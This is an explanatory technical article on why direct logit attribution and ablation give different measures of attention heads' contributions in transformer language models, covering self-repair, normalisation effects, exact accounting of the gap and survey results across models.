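# Why ablation and direct logit attribution disagree about attention heads

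## What attribution and ablation each measure

Direct logit attribution (DLA) and ablation both measure how much one part of a transformer language model contributes to a prediction. Researchers apply both to attention heads, which carry information from one word of a text to another. DLA takes a head's output in an ordinary run of the model and calculates how much that output adds to the score of a particular next word. Ablation replaces the output with something else and measures how much the score changes.

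When a head adds 0.5 to a score, removing its output often lowers the score by much less than 0.5, and for some heads by much more. Understanding why requires knowing how a transformer computes the score.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily). At each position in a text, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. Researchers therefore subtract the average logit or use a logit difference, which is the logit of one token minus the logit of a rival. For example, *Localization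 Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation, and measures the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign.

The model has a vector for each position, called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two kinds of component. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from their streams in proportion to those weights, and adds a transformed version to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a bank of neurons, often thousands of them, whose only input is the stream at its own position. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes to"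 it when it adds an output vector.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that this design makes the residual stream at any depth the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the components so far. The heads within a layer can also be separated. Software usually computes them together in one large matrix product, but the result is identical to running each head on its own and adding up the outputs.

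Two steps turn the last state of the stream into logits. The final normalisation (LayerNorm in some models, the simpler RMSNorm in others) divides the stream by a measure of its own size, and the unembedding matrix then converts the result into one logit per token. LayerNorm does a few other things besides dividing, but as Elhage and colleagues point out, these are fixed operations that an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weights. With that done, the logit of token $t$ is

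$$\ell_t = \frac{w_t \cdot r}{S} + b_t, \qquad r = e + \sum_c o_c$$

where $r$ is the final residual stream, $e$ the embedding, $o_c$ the output of component $c$, $w_t$ the unembedding vector of the token, $b_t$ a constant, and $S$ the number by which the final normalisation divides.

### Direct logit attribution

Since $r$ is a sum, the logit is a sum too, with one term per component. The term that belongs to head $h$ is its DLA:

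$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \frac{w_t \cdot o_h}{S}$$

Here $S$ keeps its value from the unmodified run. To attribute a logit difference between tokens $t$ and $u$, one replaces $w_t$ with $w_t - w_u$. A single run of the model gives the DLA of every head, which is a large part of the method's appeal. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to split each head's contribution by source token.

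Direct logit attribution developed from the "logit lens", which a LessWrong user writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure, but argued that because the stream is only a running total, it is better to multiply out the weights and see how each contributor connects to the logits.

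DLA ignores everything that happens between the head and the end of the model. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that this assumes whatever a head adds to the stream stays there unchanged until the unembedding. The architecture doesn't guarantee that. A later component can take the head's output as input and add something close to its negative without changing the head's DLA. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by the same dot product (without the division by $S$) but does not assume that the scores add up to the true effect of an intervention, because both the final normalisation and the interactions between components can be nonlinear.

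### Ablation

To ablate a head, the experimenter runs the model on the same text, swaps the head's output $o_h$ for a replacement value $\tilde{o}_h$, and lets every later component recompute from the altered stream. The ablation effect is the change in the logit:

$$A_h = \ell_t^{\,\text{ablated}} - \ell_t$$

A negative $A_h$ means that the token's logit fell. The result depends on what goes in the head's place, and there are three usual choices:

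- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a batch or dataset.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the head produced on some other input.

Zero ablation is the simplest, but it also removes the part of the output that is the same on every input, which later components may depend on. Mean ablation keeps that part. Resample ablation uses a replacement that the head actually produces on another text, but the result is noisy because it varies with the text chosen. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model, therefore drew replacements from 15 other prompts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) objects that all three methods remove an amount of the signal that depends on the data and that the experimenter never sets. An ablation effect is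 therefore an incomplete measurement unless the replacement value is reported with it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues describe both methods in the language of causal inference, which allows a term-by-term comparison. Ablation measures the total effect, which is the change in the logit when a head's output is replaced and later components are free to respond. To measure the direct effect, one replaces the head's output but holds every other component at its value from the unmodified run, so the change can reach the logits only along the residual stream. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps the head's original output but gives the later components the values they would have had under the ablation.

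DLA turns out to be a direct effect. With every other component held in place, the final stream changes by $\tilde{o}_h - o_h$ and by nothing else. If $S$ also stays at its old value, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \mathrm{DE}_h = \frac{w_t \cdot \tilde{o}_h}{S} - \frac{w_t \cdot o_h}{S}$$

The second term is the head's DLA, and the first is the same quantity computed for the replacement. Under zero ablation the first term vanishes, which leaves $\Delta \mathrm{DE}_h = -\mathrm{DLA}_h$. The minus sign is there because DLA counts what the head adds and ablation takes it away. (McGrath and colleagues derive this result and then state the equality in prose without the minus, which can confuse a reader who checks the signs.)

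Holding $S$ fixed is a simplification. Removing a head changes the size of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a different number and every component's contribution to the logit changes slightly, even if no later head or MLP layer changes its output.

### The gap and its sign

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the disagreement by subtracting the change in the head's own direct effect from the change in the logit. Call this the matched gap, because both terms use the same replacement value:

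$$G_{\text{matched}} = A_h - \Delta \mathrm{DE}_h$$

They call this quantity self-repair because it is often positive, meaning that downstream changes offset some of the lost direct effect. The term does not imply that these changes have a purpose.

Many comparisons use a simpler quantity, the raw gap, which takes the head's DLA from the unmodified run and ignores the replacement:

$$G_{\text{raw}} = A_h + \mathrm{DLA}_h = G_{\text{matched}} + \frac{w_t \cdot \tilde{o}_h}{S}$$

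In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head changes that logit by only −0.2. The difference is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so something else in the model restored 0.3 of the 0.5 lost by removing the head.

Strictly speaking, that is the raw gap, which approximates the matched gap only if the replacement, which comes from unrelated text, contributes about nothing to this token. If the replacement contributed 0.05, the head's direct effect would have fallen by 0.45, the matched gap would be 0.25, and the remaining 0.05 of the raw gap would have nothing to do with any downstream response. The assumption is reasonable for resample ablation on average, though McGrath and colleagues saw substantial variation between replacements. It is less reliable for mean ablation, because a head that raises the logit of some common token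 on nearly every input will carry that contribution into its average, where it will be wrongly counted as repair in the raw gap. Under zero ablation the two gaps are equal.

The sign of a gap is hard to interpret without the sign of the head's DLA. The second row of this table is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows are invented examples of the remaining cases. All rows assume that the replacement contributes nothing.

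| DLA | Ablation effect | Gap | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net response downstream |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | Downstream changes offset part of the loss |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 | Downstream changes more than offset the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Downstream changes deepened the loss |
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | The head acted only through later components |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Downstream changes offset the removal of a head that lowered the logit |

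Rushing and Nanda call the fourth case downstream breakage and set it aside. It deserves as much attention as the second, because the calculation does not distinguish between them. If $S$ did not change, the matched gap would equal the head's indirect effect. Any head whose output matters to a later component can therefore produce a gap, so a gap alone does not show that anything has been repaired.

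### What either number hides

McGrath and colleagues expected the ablation effect to be larger in magnitude than the DLA, because ablating a component removes its direct contribution and should also damage whatever later components build on it. For most layers and prompts they found the reverse. An analyst with only the ablation results would conclude that such a component hardly matters, although it adds a good deal to the logit of the model's top prediction in the unmodified run. DLA alone would lead the analyst to predict that the model fails without the component, but it largely doesn't.

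DLA can also mislead about what a head is doing in the first place. Janiak and colleagues found a head in the first layer of a four-layer model which, by DLA, favoured "bottom" over "top" in a sentence about where something sits in a cupboard. They then fed that head unrelated text, and its DLA stayed about the same. Whatever the head was adding, it had not worked it out from the sentence. (This was a test of the attribution. It does not measure how far the logit falls when one ablates the head.)

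*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a related pattern on NoLiMa, a benchmark that tests whether models can retrieve a fact from a long text. Some heads add a lot to the correct answer's logit while drawing mostly on positions other than the one that holds the fact. Mean-ablating these heads left ROUGE-L scores near their baseline, much as ablating random heads did. ROUGE-L measures how closely the generated wording matches a reference answer, and a logit can fall without changing that wording. The result therefore suggests that attribution and ablation disagree about these heads, but it doesn't measure the gap in logits.

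The opposite error is to conclude from a DLA near zero that a head doesn't matter. Elhage and colleagues describe a pair of heads that provides a counterexample. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again, and count each word as one token. At the second "Mr", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first one and raises the logit of "Dursley". To find that token, it relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has added to the stream at "Dursley" the information that "Mr" came just before. The previous-token head's output there has a DLA of exactly zero for the prediction, because only components at the position of the prediction have a direct path to its logits. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale in the model they studied, where ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

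An analyst who ranked components by DLA would discard the previous-token head. With an ablation ranking, the analyst would keep the head but might well describe it as promoting "Dursley", when it only records which token came before each one.

DLA measures a head's direct effect in the run that took place, while ablation measures what changes in a different run where the head's output is replaced. Rushing and Nanda consider a head with a high direct effect whose loss the rest of the model fully makes up for, and they leave open whether such a head is irrelevant or is important and compensated for. The choice of measure affects circuit analysis, which tries to isolate the small set of components responsible for a behaviour. Rushing and Nanda think that the most important components will usually stand out even when ablation understates their importance, because importance is so unevenly spread,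 but that borderline ones may be wrongly included or left out.

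## What the gap is made of, by exact accounting

Some of the disagreement between DLA and ablation arises because the two methods start from different baselines, may cover different positions in the text, and often use different units. Any of these differences can produce an apparent gap even when no later component changes its contribution to the prediction. Once both numbers use the same baseline, positions and units, the rest of the gap splits exactly into changes in later heads, changes in later MLP layers and a change in the final normalisation.

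The running example is an invented head. Its DLA for the correct token is 0.50, its replacement value would add 0.10 to the same logit, and that logit is 12 in the unmodified run.

### Baselines, positions and units

Because DLA measures a head's contribution relative to zero, the raw gap includes whatever the replacement value adds to the logit. The replacement value adds 0.10 for the example head, so ablation would lower the logit by only 0.40 even if nothing downstream changed.

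This mismatch can be as large as the DLA itself. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider replacing activations on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with activations from the same sentence about Joe Biden. The swap identifies components that handle the difference between the two leaders, but misses those that only encode that the answer should be a country. Suppose a head of the second kind adds 0.5 to the "Germany" logit on both prompts. Its DLA is 0.5 and its ablation effect is zero. The raw gap is therefore 0.5 even though no later component has compensated, while the matched gap is correctly zero.

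Position also contributes to the gap, because DLA covers only the head's output at the final position, where the model makes its prediction, while many experimenters replace the output at every position. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to damage, does this to retrieval heads. It uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The study picks the heads with a two-part score. One part measures attention from the final position to "Mary" when the model predicts "Mary", and the other measures attention from the second "John" back to the first. A head that scores well on the second part does some of its work at the second "John", several words before the prediction. Zeroing the head everywhere removes that work, which its DLA never included.

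Ablating a head at every position is valid, because its outputs at earlier positions are part of its total effect, but it measures more than DLA does. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* intervenes only at the final position, which keeps the two methods comparable. An experimenter can run both versions of the ablation to see how much of the gap depends on earlier positions.

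Units cause the third mismatch. DLA is measured in logits, while researchers often score ablations by probability or accuracy, both of which saturate. If only two tokens compete and the logit difference between them falls from 6 to 5.5, the probability of the favoured token falls from 0.9975 to 0.9959. If the difference starts at 0.25, the same half-logit loss lowers that probability from 0.56 to 0.44 and flips the answer. When the model is nearly certain, ablation can therefore remove a head's whole direct effect and barely change the score, which looks like self-repair. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme case, in which raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires adding 9.22 logits, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by 0.01.

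Accuracy is an even coarser measure. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5 on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. If the difference fell by 0.5, the right name would still be about 20 times as probable, and a typical answer would stay correct.

The choice of unit can also change which part of the text seems to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) scores the same patches to MLP layers in GPT-2 XL by both probability and logit difference. A ratio measuring the weight of the effect on the last token of the sentence's subject was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With another method of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

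Papers often report attribution and ablation side by side, though the results aren't meant to be subtracted. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, reports DLA for the correct token's logit but scores its mean ablations of attention blocks by accuracy on each task. Each measure can be informative by itself, but a reader who compared them to look for self-repair would have to account for differences in both baseline and unit.

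### Deriving the identity

The matched gap is the difference between a head's ablation effect and its direct logit attribution when both are in logits and use the same replacement value. If the ablation covers earlier positions, the gap also includes their influence. Rushing and Nanda break the gap down by component, and the breakdown follows from the logit formula in a few lines.

Write $a_c$ for the direct effect of component $c$ in the unmodified run. In the ablated run the component may produce a different output $o'_c$ at the final position. Write $a'_c$ for the direct effect of that new output, still dividing by the old scale $S$:

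$$a_c = \frac{w_t \cdot o_c}{S}, \qquad a'_c = \frac{w_t \cdot o'_c}{S}, \qquad \Delta a_c = a'_c - a_c$$

Counting the embedding as a component, the unmodified logit is $\ell_t = b_t + \sum_c a_c$. The ablated run actually divides by a new scale, $S'$, so its logit is

$$\ell'_t = b_t + \frac{S}{S'}\sum_c a'_c$$

Subtracting the first logit from the second gives the ablation effect:

$$A_h = \sum_c \Delta a_c + N, \qquad N = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\sum_c a'_c$$

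Components before the ablated head can't respond to it, so their $\Delta a_c$ is zero. The head's own $\Delta a_c$ is $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$, the change in its direct effect. Moving that to the other side leaves the matched gap:

$$G_{\text{matched}} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta a_c + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta a_c + N$$

Which components count as later depends on the architecture. In GPT-2, each MLP layer comes after the attention heads of its own layer, so its input includes their output. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel on the same input, so ablating a head cannot change the output of the MLP in the same layer. Both sums are therefore empty for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, and the whole matched gap at the final position comes from normalisation.

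Now suppose that ablating the example head raises the direct effects of later heads by 0.183 in total, lowers those of later MLP layers by 0.050, and shrinks the residual stream so that $S/S' = 1.01$. With $b_t$ set to zero for simplicity, the account is:

| Source of the change | Logits |
|---|---|
| The head's own direct effect, from 0.50 to 0.10 | −0.400 |
| Later heads | +0.183 |
| Later MLP layers | −0.050 |
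| Final normalisation | +0.117 |
| Total change in the logit | −0.150 |

Ablating the head lowers the logit by about 0.15, which is 0.35 less than its DLA of 0.50. The replacement's own contribution accounts for 0.10 of this raw gap, leaving a matched gap of 0.25. Later components account for about 0.13 of the matched gap and the normalisation for about 0.12.

McGrath and colleagues add up only the changes in later attention and MLP layers, and call the sum the compensatory effect. In this example their measure would give 0.13 where Rushing and Nanda's would give 0.25, so figures from the two papers aren't interchangeable.

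The same identity covers heads with no direct effect. Agarwal and colleagues found late heads in Gemma, a Google model, whose DLA for the sign the model wrote was zero. Ablating them on one set of problems still changed that sign's lead over its rival, and the researchers conclude that the heads act through later MLP layers. In the accounting, such a head's own entry is zero, so the gap equals the entire ablation effect.

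### The normalisation term

It may seem strange that a one per cent change in scale can matter almost as much as everything the later components did. Rewriting the ablation effect in terms of the original logit shows why:

$$A_h = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(\ell_t - b_t) + \frac{S}{S'}\sum_c \Delta a_c$$

Rushing and Nanda derive this for a head in the last layer of a parallel model, where the only direct effect that changes is the head's own. The algebra is the same when later components change as well. (They leave out $b_t$, which is usually a small matter. Gupta and colleagues' account of GPT-2 XL misses by less than 0.004 logits, which they put down to a constant from the final normalisation.)

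In the example, the direct effects change by −0.267 in total, so the formula gives $0.01 \times 12 + 1.01 \times (-0.267)$, or about −0.15, which agrees with the table. Dividing by a number one per cent smaller adds 0.12, nearly a quarter of this head's DLA, because the change in scale multiplies the whole logit, which is 24 times as large as that DLA. The entry in the table is 0.117 because the rescaling also slightly enlarges the loss of 0.267.

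A logit difference is much less affected by this. If the rival token's logit is 11, the first term of the formula adds 0.12 to one token and 0.11 to the other, so their difference grows by only 0.01. The effect is larger when the two tokens' logits are far apart. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the difference between tokens that are 10 logits apart. Two studies of the same head can therefore report quite different gaps because one measures a single logit and the other a logit difference.

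The direction of the effect depends on how the head's output lies relative to the rest of the stream. Let $q$ be everything in the final stream except the output $o_h$ (after the centring step, in a model with LayerNorm). If nothing downstream responds, zero ablation changes the squared length of the stream from $|q + o_h|^2$ to $|q|^2$, a fall of

$$2\,q \cdot o_h + |o_h|^2$$

This is positive unless the head's output points fairly strongly against the rest of the stream. Even an output at right angles to everything else adds length, so zeroing it usually makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and raises logits that were already positive. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with another vector, which restores much of the lost length if it is about as long as the original, but doesn't restore the original's alignment with the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly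 predicts the correct token, other components are probably predicting it too and adding outputs in similar directions, which an output from unrelated text is unlikely to match.

A ratio below one instead lowers a positive logit. Gupta and colleagues found that the normalisation term turned slightly negative once they ablated more than about 140 heads in GPT-2 XL, so it added to the damage.

Whether this rescaling term belongs in the gap depends partly on how the direct effect is defined. Rushing and Nanda's definition puts it there. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a head's direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream and recomputing the last normalisation, so the part of the rescaling that the head causes directly counts towards its direct effect. If zeroing the example head gave the same ratio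 of 1.01, its direct effect by this definition would be $12 - 1.01 \times 11.5 = 0.385$, and DLA would overestimate it. For heads in GPT-2 Small, the two measures differed on average by about half the size of the effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, they agreed exactly.

Rushing and Nanda calculate the normalisation term by subtraction, as whatever the heads and MLP layers leave unexplained. This is legitimate, but the effect of a component missing from the sum, or of a bug in the code, would also be counted as normalisation. Recording $S$ and $S'$ and computing $N$ directly gives an independent check.

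### Two toy functions with the same total effect

McGrath and colleagues use a pair of toy functions to show that a total effect of zero can have quite different causes. A component takes in a number $u$ and passes it on as $x$. A second component adds some function of $x$ and $u$, so the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Ablation sets $x$ to zero. What must $f$ be for $y$ not to change?

One answer is erasure, $f = -x$. The second component cancels whatever the first one produces, and $y$ is zero with or without the ablation. The other answer is self-repair: $f$ is zero as long as $x$ equals $u$, and becomes $u$ when it doesn't. Here the second component does nothing until the first one fails, and then it supplies the missing amount. With $u = 0.5$ the two cases look like this:

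| | $x$ before → after | $f$ before → after | $y$ before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.5 → 0 | −0.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Self-repair | 0.5 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |

In both rows the first component's contribution changes by −0.5 and the second's by +0.5. The identity contains only changes, so we can't use it to distinguish a component whose effect never reached the output from one whose effect did reach it but was replaced by another component after ablation.

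The two cases differ in the second component's value before the ablation, which is −0.5 under erasure and zero under self-repair. To distinguish them, an analyst therefore needs the direct effects from the unmodified run as well as the differences. Real components may also cancel or replace only part of the amount. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that depends on it adds $-0.7x$. Zeroing the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the gap is $0.7x$.

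Even a negative value before the ablation doesn't prove erasure, which requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. Rushing and Nanda point out that a third component further upstream might drive both the positive and the negative contribution. Ablating the positive component would then leave the negative one unchanged, and there would be no gap to explain.

### Where the gap sits, and why it is there

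The identity holds for every head, text and replacement value because it only rearranges the formula for the logit. In *Causal Localization*, the leftover terms likewise exist by definition, and the claim that they are small is a separate assumption. An account that adds up is therefore no evidence for any particular explanation. It shows which components changed their contributions, but not what caused the changes.

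Gupta and colleagues use a version of the identity that lists copy-suppression heads separately. These heads lower the logit of a token that earlier components already predict and that appears earlier in the text. In Pythia models of several sizes, the researchers ablated enough retrieval heads to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect from the difference between the right and wrong names. Here are their averages for three of the models, over 2,000 prompts that they had not used to choose the heads, with the signs changed to match the convention used above:

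| | 410M parameters | 1B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated heads | −0.797 | −0.795 | −0.851 |
| Copy-suppression heads | +0.583 | −0.045 | +0.076 |
| Other heads | +0.171 | +1.106 | +0.071 |
| MLP layers | −0.010 | −0.085 | +0.073 |
| Normalisation | +0.120 | +0.045 | +0.049 |
| Change in logit difference | +0.067 | +0.226 | −0.581 |

The two smaller models both finished with a slightly larger preference for the right name than they began with, but for different reasons, which the bottom row alone doesn't show. In the 410M model, most of the gap comes from copy-suppression heads that subtracted less than before, while in the 1B model it comes from other heads that added more.

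Exact accounting of the gap doesn't show what the downstream heads were responding to. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when a component's whole output is replaced. Component A may influence the prediction only through component B, or A may influence it directly while B reads A's output and boosts or cancels it. Distinguishing them requires path patching, which changes A's output only along chosen connections.

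Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this kind by removing the retrieval heads' output from the input of selected later heads while leaving it in the input of every other component. The copy-suppression heads still subtracted less, so they depend on that output directly. The backup heads, which had added more after the full ablation, barely changed or added slightly less. Losing the retrieval heads' output from their own input therefore doesn't by itself explain why they add more after a full ablation. Both groups can have positive entries in the same account, but for different reasons.

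The size of an entry also doesn't show how much the outcome depends on that component. Gupta and colleagues repeated the ablation while holding selected heads at their unmodified outputs at the final position, so they could not respond. In the 12B model, where the other heads contribute a net +0.071, freezing the main responders lowered the outcome by about 0.30 logits.

In the 1B model, a single backup head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response among the other heads on the prompts used for selection. The other heads' net contribution in the table is 1.106 logits, yet holding the backup head fixed lowered the logit difference by only about 0.10, leaving it 0.125 above its starting value. When the researchers also held the copy-suppression heads fixed, the logit difference fell by 0.815, slightly more than the direct effect they had removed. The copy-suppression heads, whose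 entry in the table is −0.045, seem to contribute almost nothing to the gap when the backup head can respond, but most of it when that head is held fixed.

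## How large the gap is across heads, layers and models

Two surveys provide most of the evidence on how common gaps between ablation and direct logit attribution are and how large they usually get. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers in 2023, and Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in 2024. Both surveys measured models from 2023 or earlier. Results on newer models come from narrower experiments, few of which were designed to measure the gap.

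### Whole layers in a Chinchilla model

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact dataset with the last part missing. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". On each of 1,209 prompts, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, always at the last token, and tracked the logit of the token the model had ranked first.

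These are whole attention layers, not individual heads. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so ablating the layer removes heads that raise the token's logit together with heads that lower it. It also removes any heads in that layer that might have compensated for one another's removal.

DLA and the ablation effect were poorly correlated across prompts in all but the late layers. One would expect agreement there, because little of the model comes afterward to respond to the ablation.

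The compensation was much more regular. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a line across the prompts relating the layer's direct effect to the total change in later layers' direct effects. The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. Its slope was below one at every layer past 13, so the compensation grew more slowly than the loss. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, they estimate that later layers restored about 70% of the lost logits.

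The 92% measures how predictable the compensation is, while the 70% measures how much of the loss it makes up. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of every loss, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the model would still lose 90% of the direct effect.

How can DLA predict the compensation so well and the ablation effect so badly? Write $D$ for a layer's DLA on a given prompt and $C$ for the compensation. Leaving aside the final normalisation and whatever the replacement value contributes, the ablation effect is $A = -D + C$. Now suppose that the compensation is 70% of the direct effect plus some variation $\varepsilon$ that is unrelated to $D$:

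$$C = 0.7D + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = -0.3D + \varepsilon$$

Most of the dependence on $D$ cancels in $A$, but all of the unrelated variation remains. If $D$ explains 92% of the variance in $C$, it explains only about 68% of the variance in $A$. If it explains half of the variance in $C$, it explains only about 16% in $A$. So we should expect a weak correlation between the two measures when a model makes up for most of a loss, but not very consistently.

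The line at layer 23, the survey's best-fitting example of compensation, is also less relevant to attention heads than it looks, because almost all of the compensation there came from later MLP layers. These had been lowering the token's logit and now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after later attention layers that contribute more once an earlier one is removed, but with depth the response shifted from later attention layers towards later MLP layers.

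These findings cover one model and one kind of prompt, and McGrath and colleagues left open how often the effect occurs across the full range of training text.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda studied the same question for single heads instead of layers. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, the large, varied text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They recorded each head's direct effect on the logit of the actual next token, then resample-ablated each head separately. They repeated the survey on other Pythia models, GPT-2 models and LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using fewer tokens for some models.

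Rushing and Nanda tracked the correct next token, which the model may have given a low probability, whereas the earlier survey by McGrath and colleagues tracked the token the model gave the highest probability.

Many heads in Pythia-1B showed a positive gap on average, meaning that ablating them lowered the correct token's logit by less than their DLA. Many later-layer heads in the other models did too. Some of the Pythia-1B heads were in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can respond to ablation. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the logit slightly on average.

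Rushing and Nanda regard a direct effect above about 1 logit as significant in many models, and report that it can occasionally reach 4. They don't give a typical percentage for the gap because they think the data rule one out. For example, they say their results immediately falsify the claim that 70% of every late head's direct effect gets repaired. McGrath and colleagues reported 70% for middle layers, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to individual heads.

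Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to show any repair. This may not mean much for previous-token heads, because they often have no direct effect to repair. Induction heads do have one, so their apparent lack of repair is more interesting, but it needs a proper measurement.

### Variation from token to token

The gap varies widely around these averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted DLA against the ablation effect for four heads in Pythia-410M, using 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads, head 11 in layer 22 and head 6 in layer 20, show repair on average, but on individual tokens the gap ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole direct effect.

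When the gap exceeds the direct effect, ablating a helpful head raises the correct token's logit, which Rushing and Nanda call overcorrection. Some of the scatter may come from the replacement values, whose effects vary a lot.

Head 14 in layer 20 (L20H14) has substantial direct effects on some tokens, but the size of its direct effect on a token has no clear relation to how ablating the head changes that token's logit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the rest of the model may compensate almost completely for the loss of the direct effect.

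That would produce the pattern, but the calculation for Chinchilla suggests that a head whose loss is only 70% repaired can also show a very weak correlation, if the repair varies enough from token to token. Averaging the ablation effect over tokens where the head has a large DLA would distinguish the two cases. The average would be close to zero if repair is nearly complete and about −0.3 times the DLA if repair is 70%, however noisy the individual tokens are.

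### What the choice of tokens does to an average

To compare models, Rushing and Nanda kept, for each head, only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens. Out of a million tokens, that leaves 20,000 for each head.

The choice of tokens greatly affects the average gap. For example, a hypothetical head might have a DLA of 1.0 on 2% of tokens, where the gap is 0.6, and a DLA of 0.01 on the rest, where there is no gap. Its average gap is 0.6 on the selected tokens and 0.012 on the whole text, which is 50 times smaller. Both averages are correct, but the first describes what happens when the head is doing something noticeable, while the second describes what ablating it does to an ordinary token.

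The selected tokens are also unusual in ways that may enlarge the gap. Where one head strongly predicts the right token, other components probably do too, so the token's logit is likely to be high already and the final normalisation has more to magnify. More heads may also be able to do the same job. We therefore can't infer from these tokens how much repair occurs when the same head makes a modest contribution.

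Each head has its own top 2%, so comparing two heads or averaging over a layer mixes results from different pieces of text. Keeping only the top 2% also leaves out the tokens on which a head lowers the correct logit.

This selection would not by itself create a gap. Rushing and Nanda chose the tokens by their direct effect in the unmodified run, without regard to how the model responded to ablation. If later components responded at random, with no tendency to offset the loss, the average gap on those tokens would still be about zero. Choosing the tokens with the largest gaps, by contrast, would have produced an average above zero even if the responses were random.

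Averages of percentages can also be dominated by a few tokens on which the head does almost nothing. A gap of 0.05 is 10% of a direct effect of 0.5 but 500% of a direct effect of 0.01. Rushing and Nanda had this problem when they estimated how much of the direct effect the final normalisation restores, so they used only the top 2% of tokens and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

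The cap can also bias the average. If the figure is −60% on one token and +60% on another, the true average is zero, but the cap turns −60% into 0 and raises the average to 30%. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this difficulty and ask readers to treat their figure as a rough indication. Dividing the average gap by the average direct effect would avoid the cap and keep tokens with tiny direct effects from dominating, but one would still need to report the spread separately.

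### Evidence from newer experiments

Agarwal and colleagues come close to comparing DLA and ablation on a single head in more recent models. In their study of sign errors, the same head in a Llama model had the strongest DLA on two sets of errors, contributing −0.53 logits to the written sign's lead on one set and +0.66 on the other. When they mean-ablated heads one at a time, no Llama head they tested changed the lead by more than 0.09, and no head in a Qwen model changed it by more than 0.17.

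Taken at face value, the Llama figures suggest that the effect of ablation is at most about a sixth of the strongest head's DLA, but the two measurements aren't matched. The DLA figures come from the problems the researchers used to look for important components, while at least some of the Llama ablations used a separate set. Mean ablation could also shrink the measured effect, since it leaves a head's average contribution in place. That looks less likely to explain the gap, because zero ablation produced similar results wherever the researchers ran both. A proper estimate would need DLA and ablation measurements for the same head on the same problems.

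*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* covers six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. Ablating up to 50 heads at once, all with large contributions from outside the passage that holds the relevant fact, left ROUGE-L near its baseline on 800 test questions. This looks like a clearer case of the gap, but ROUGE-L can miss a fall in a logit.

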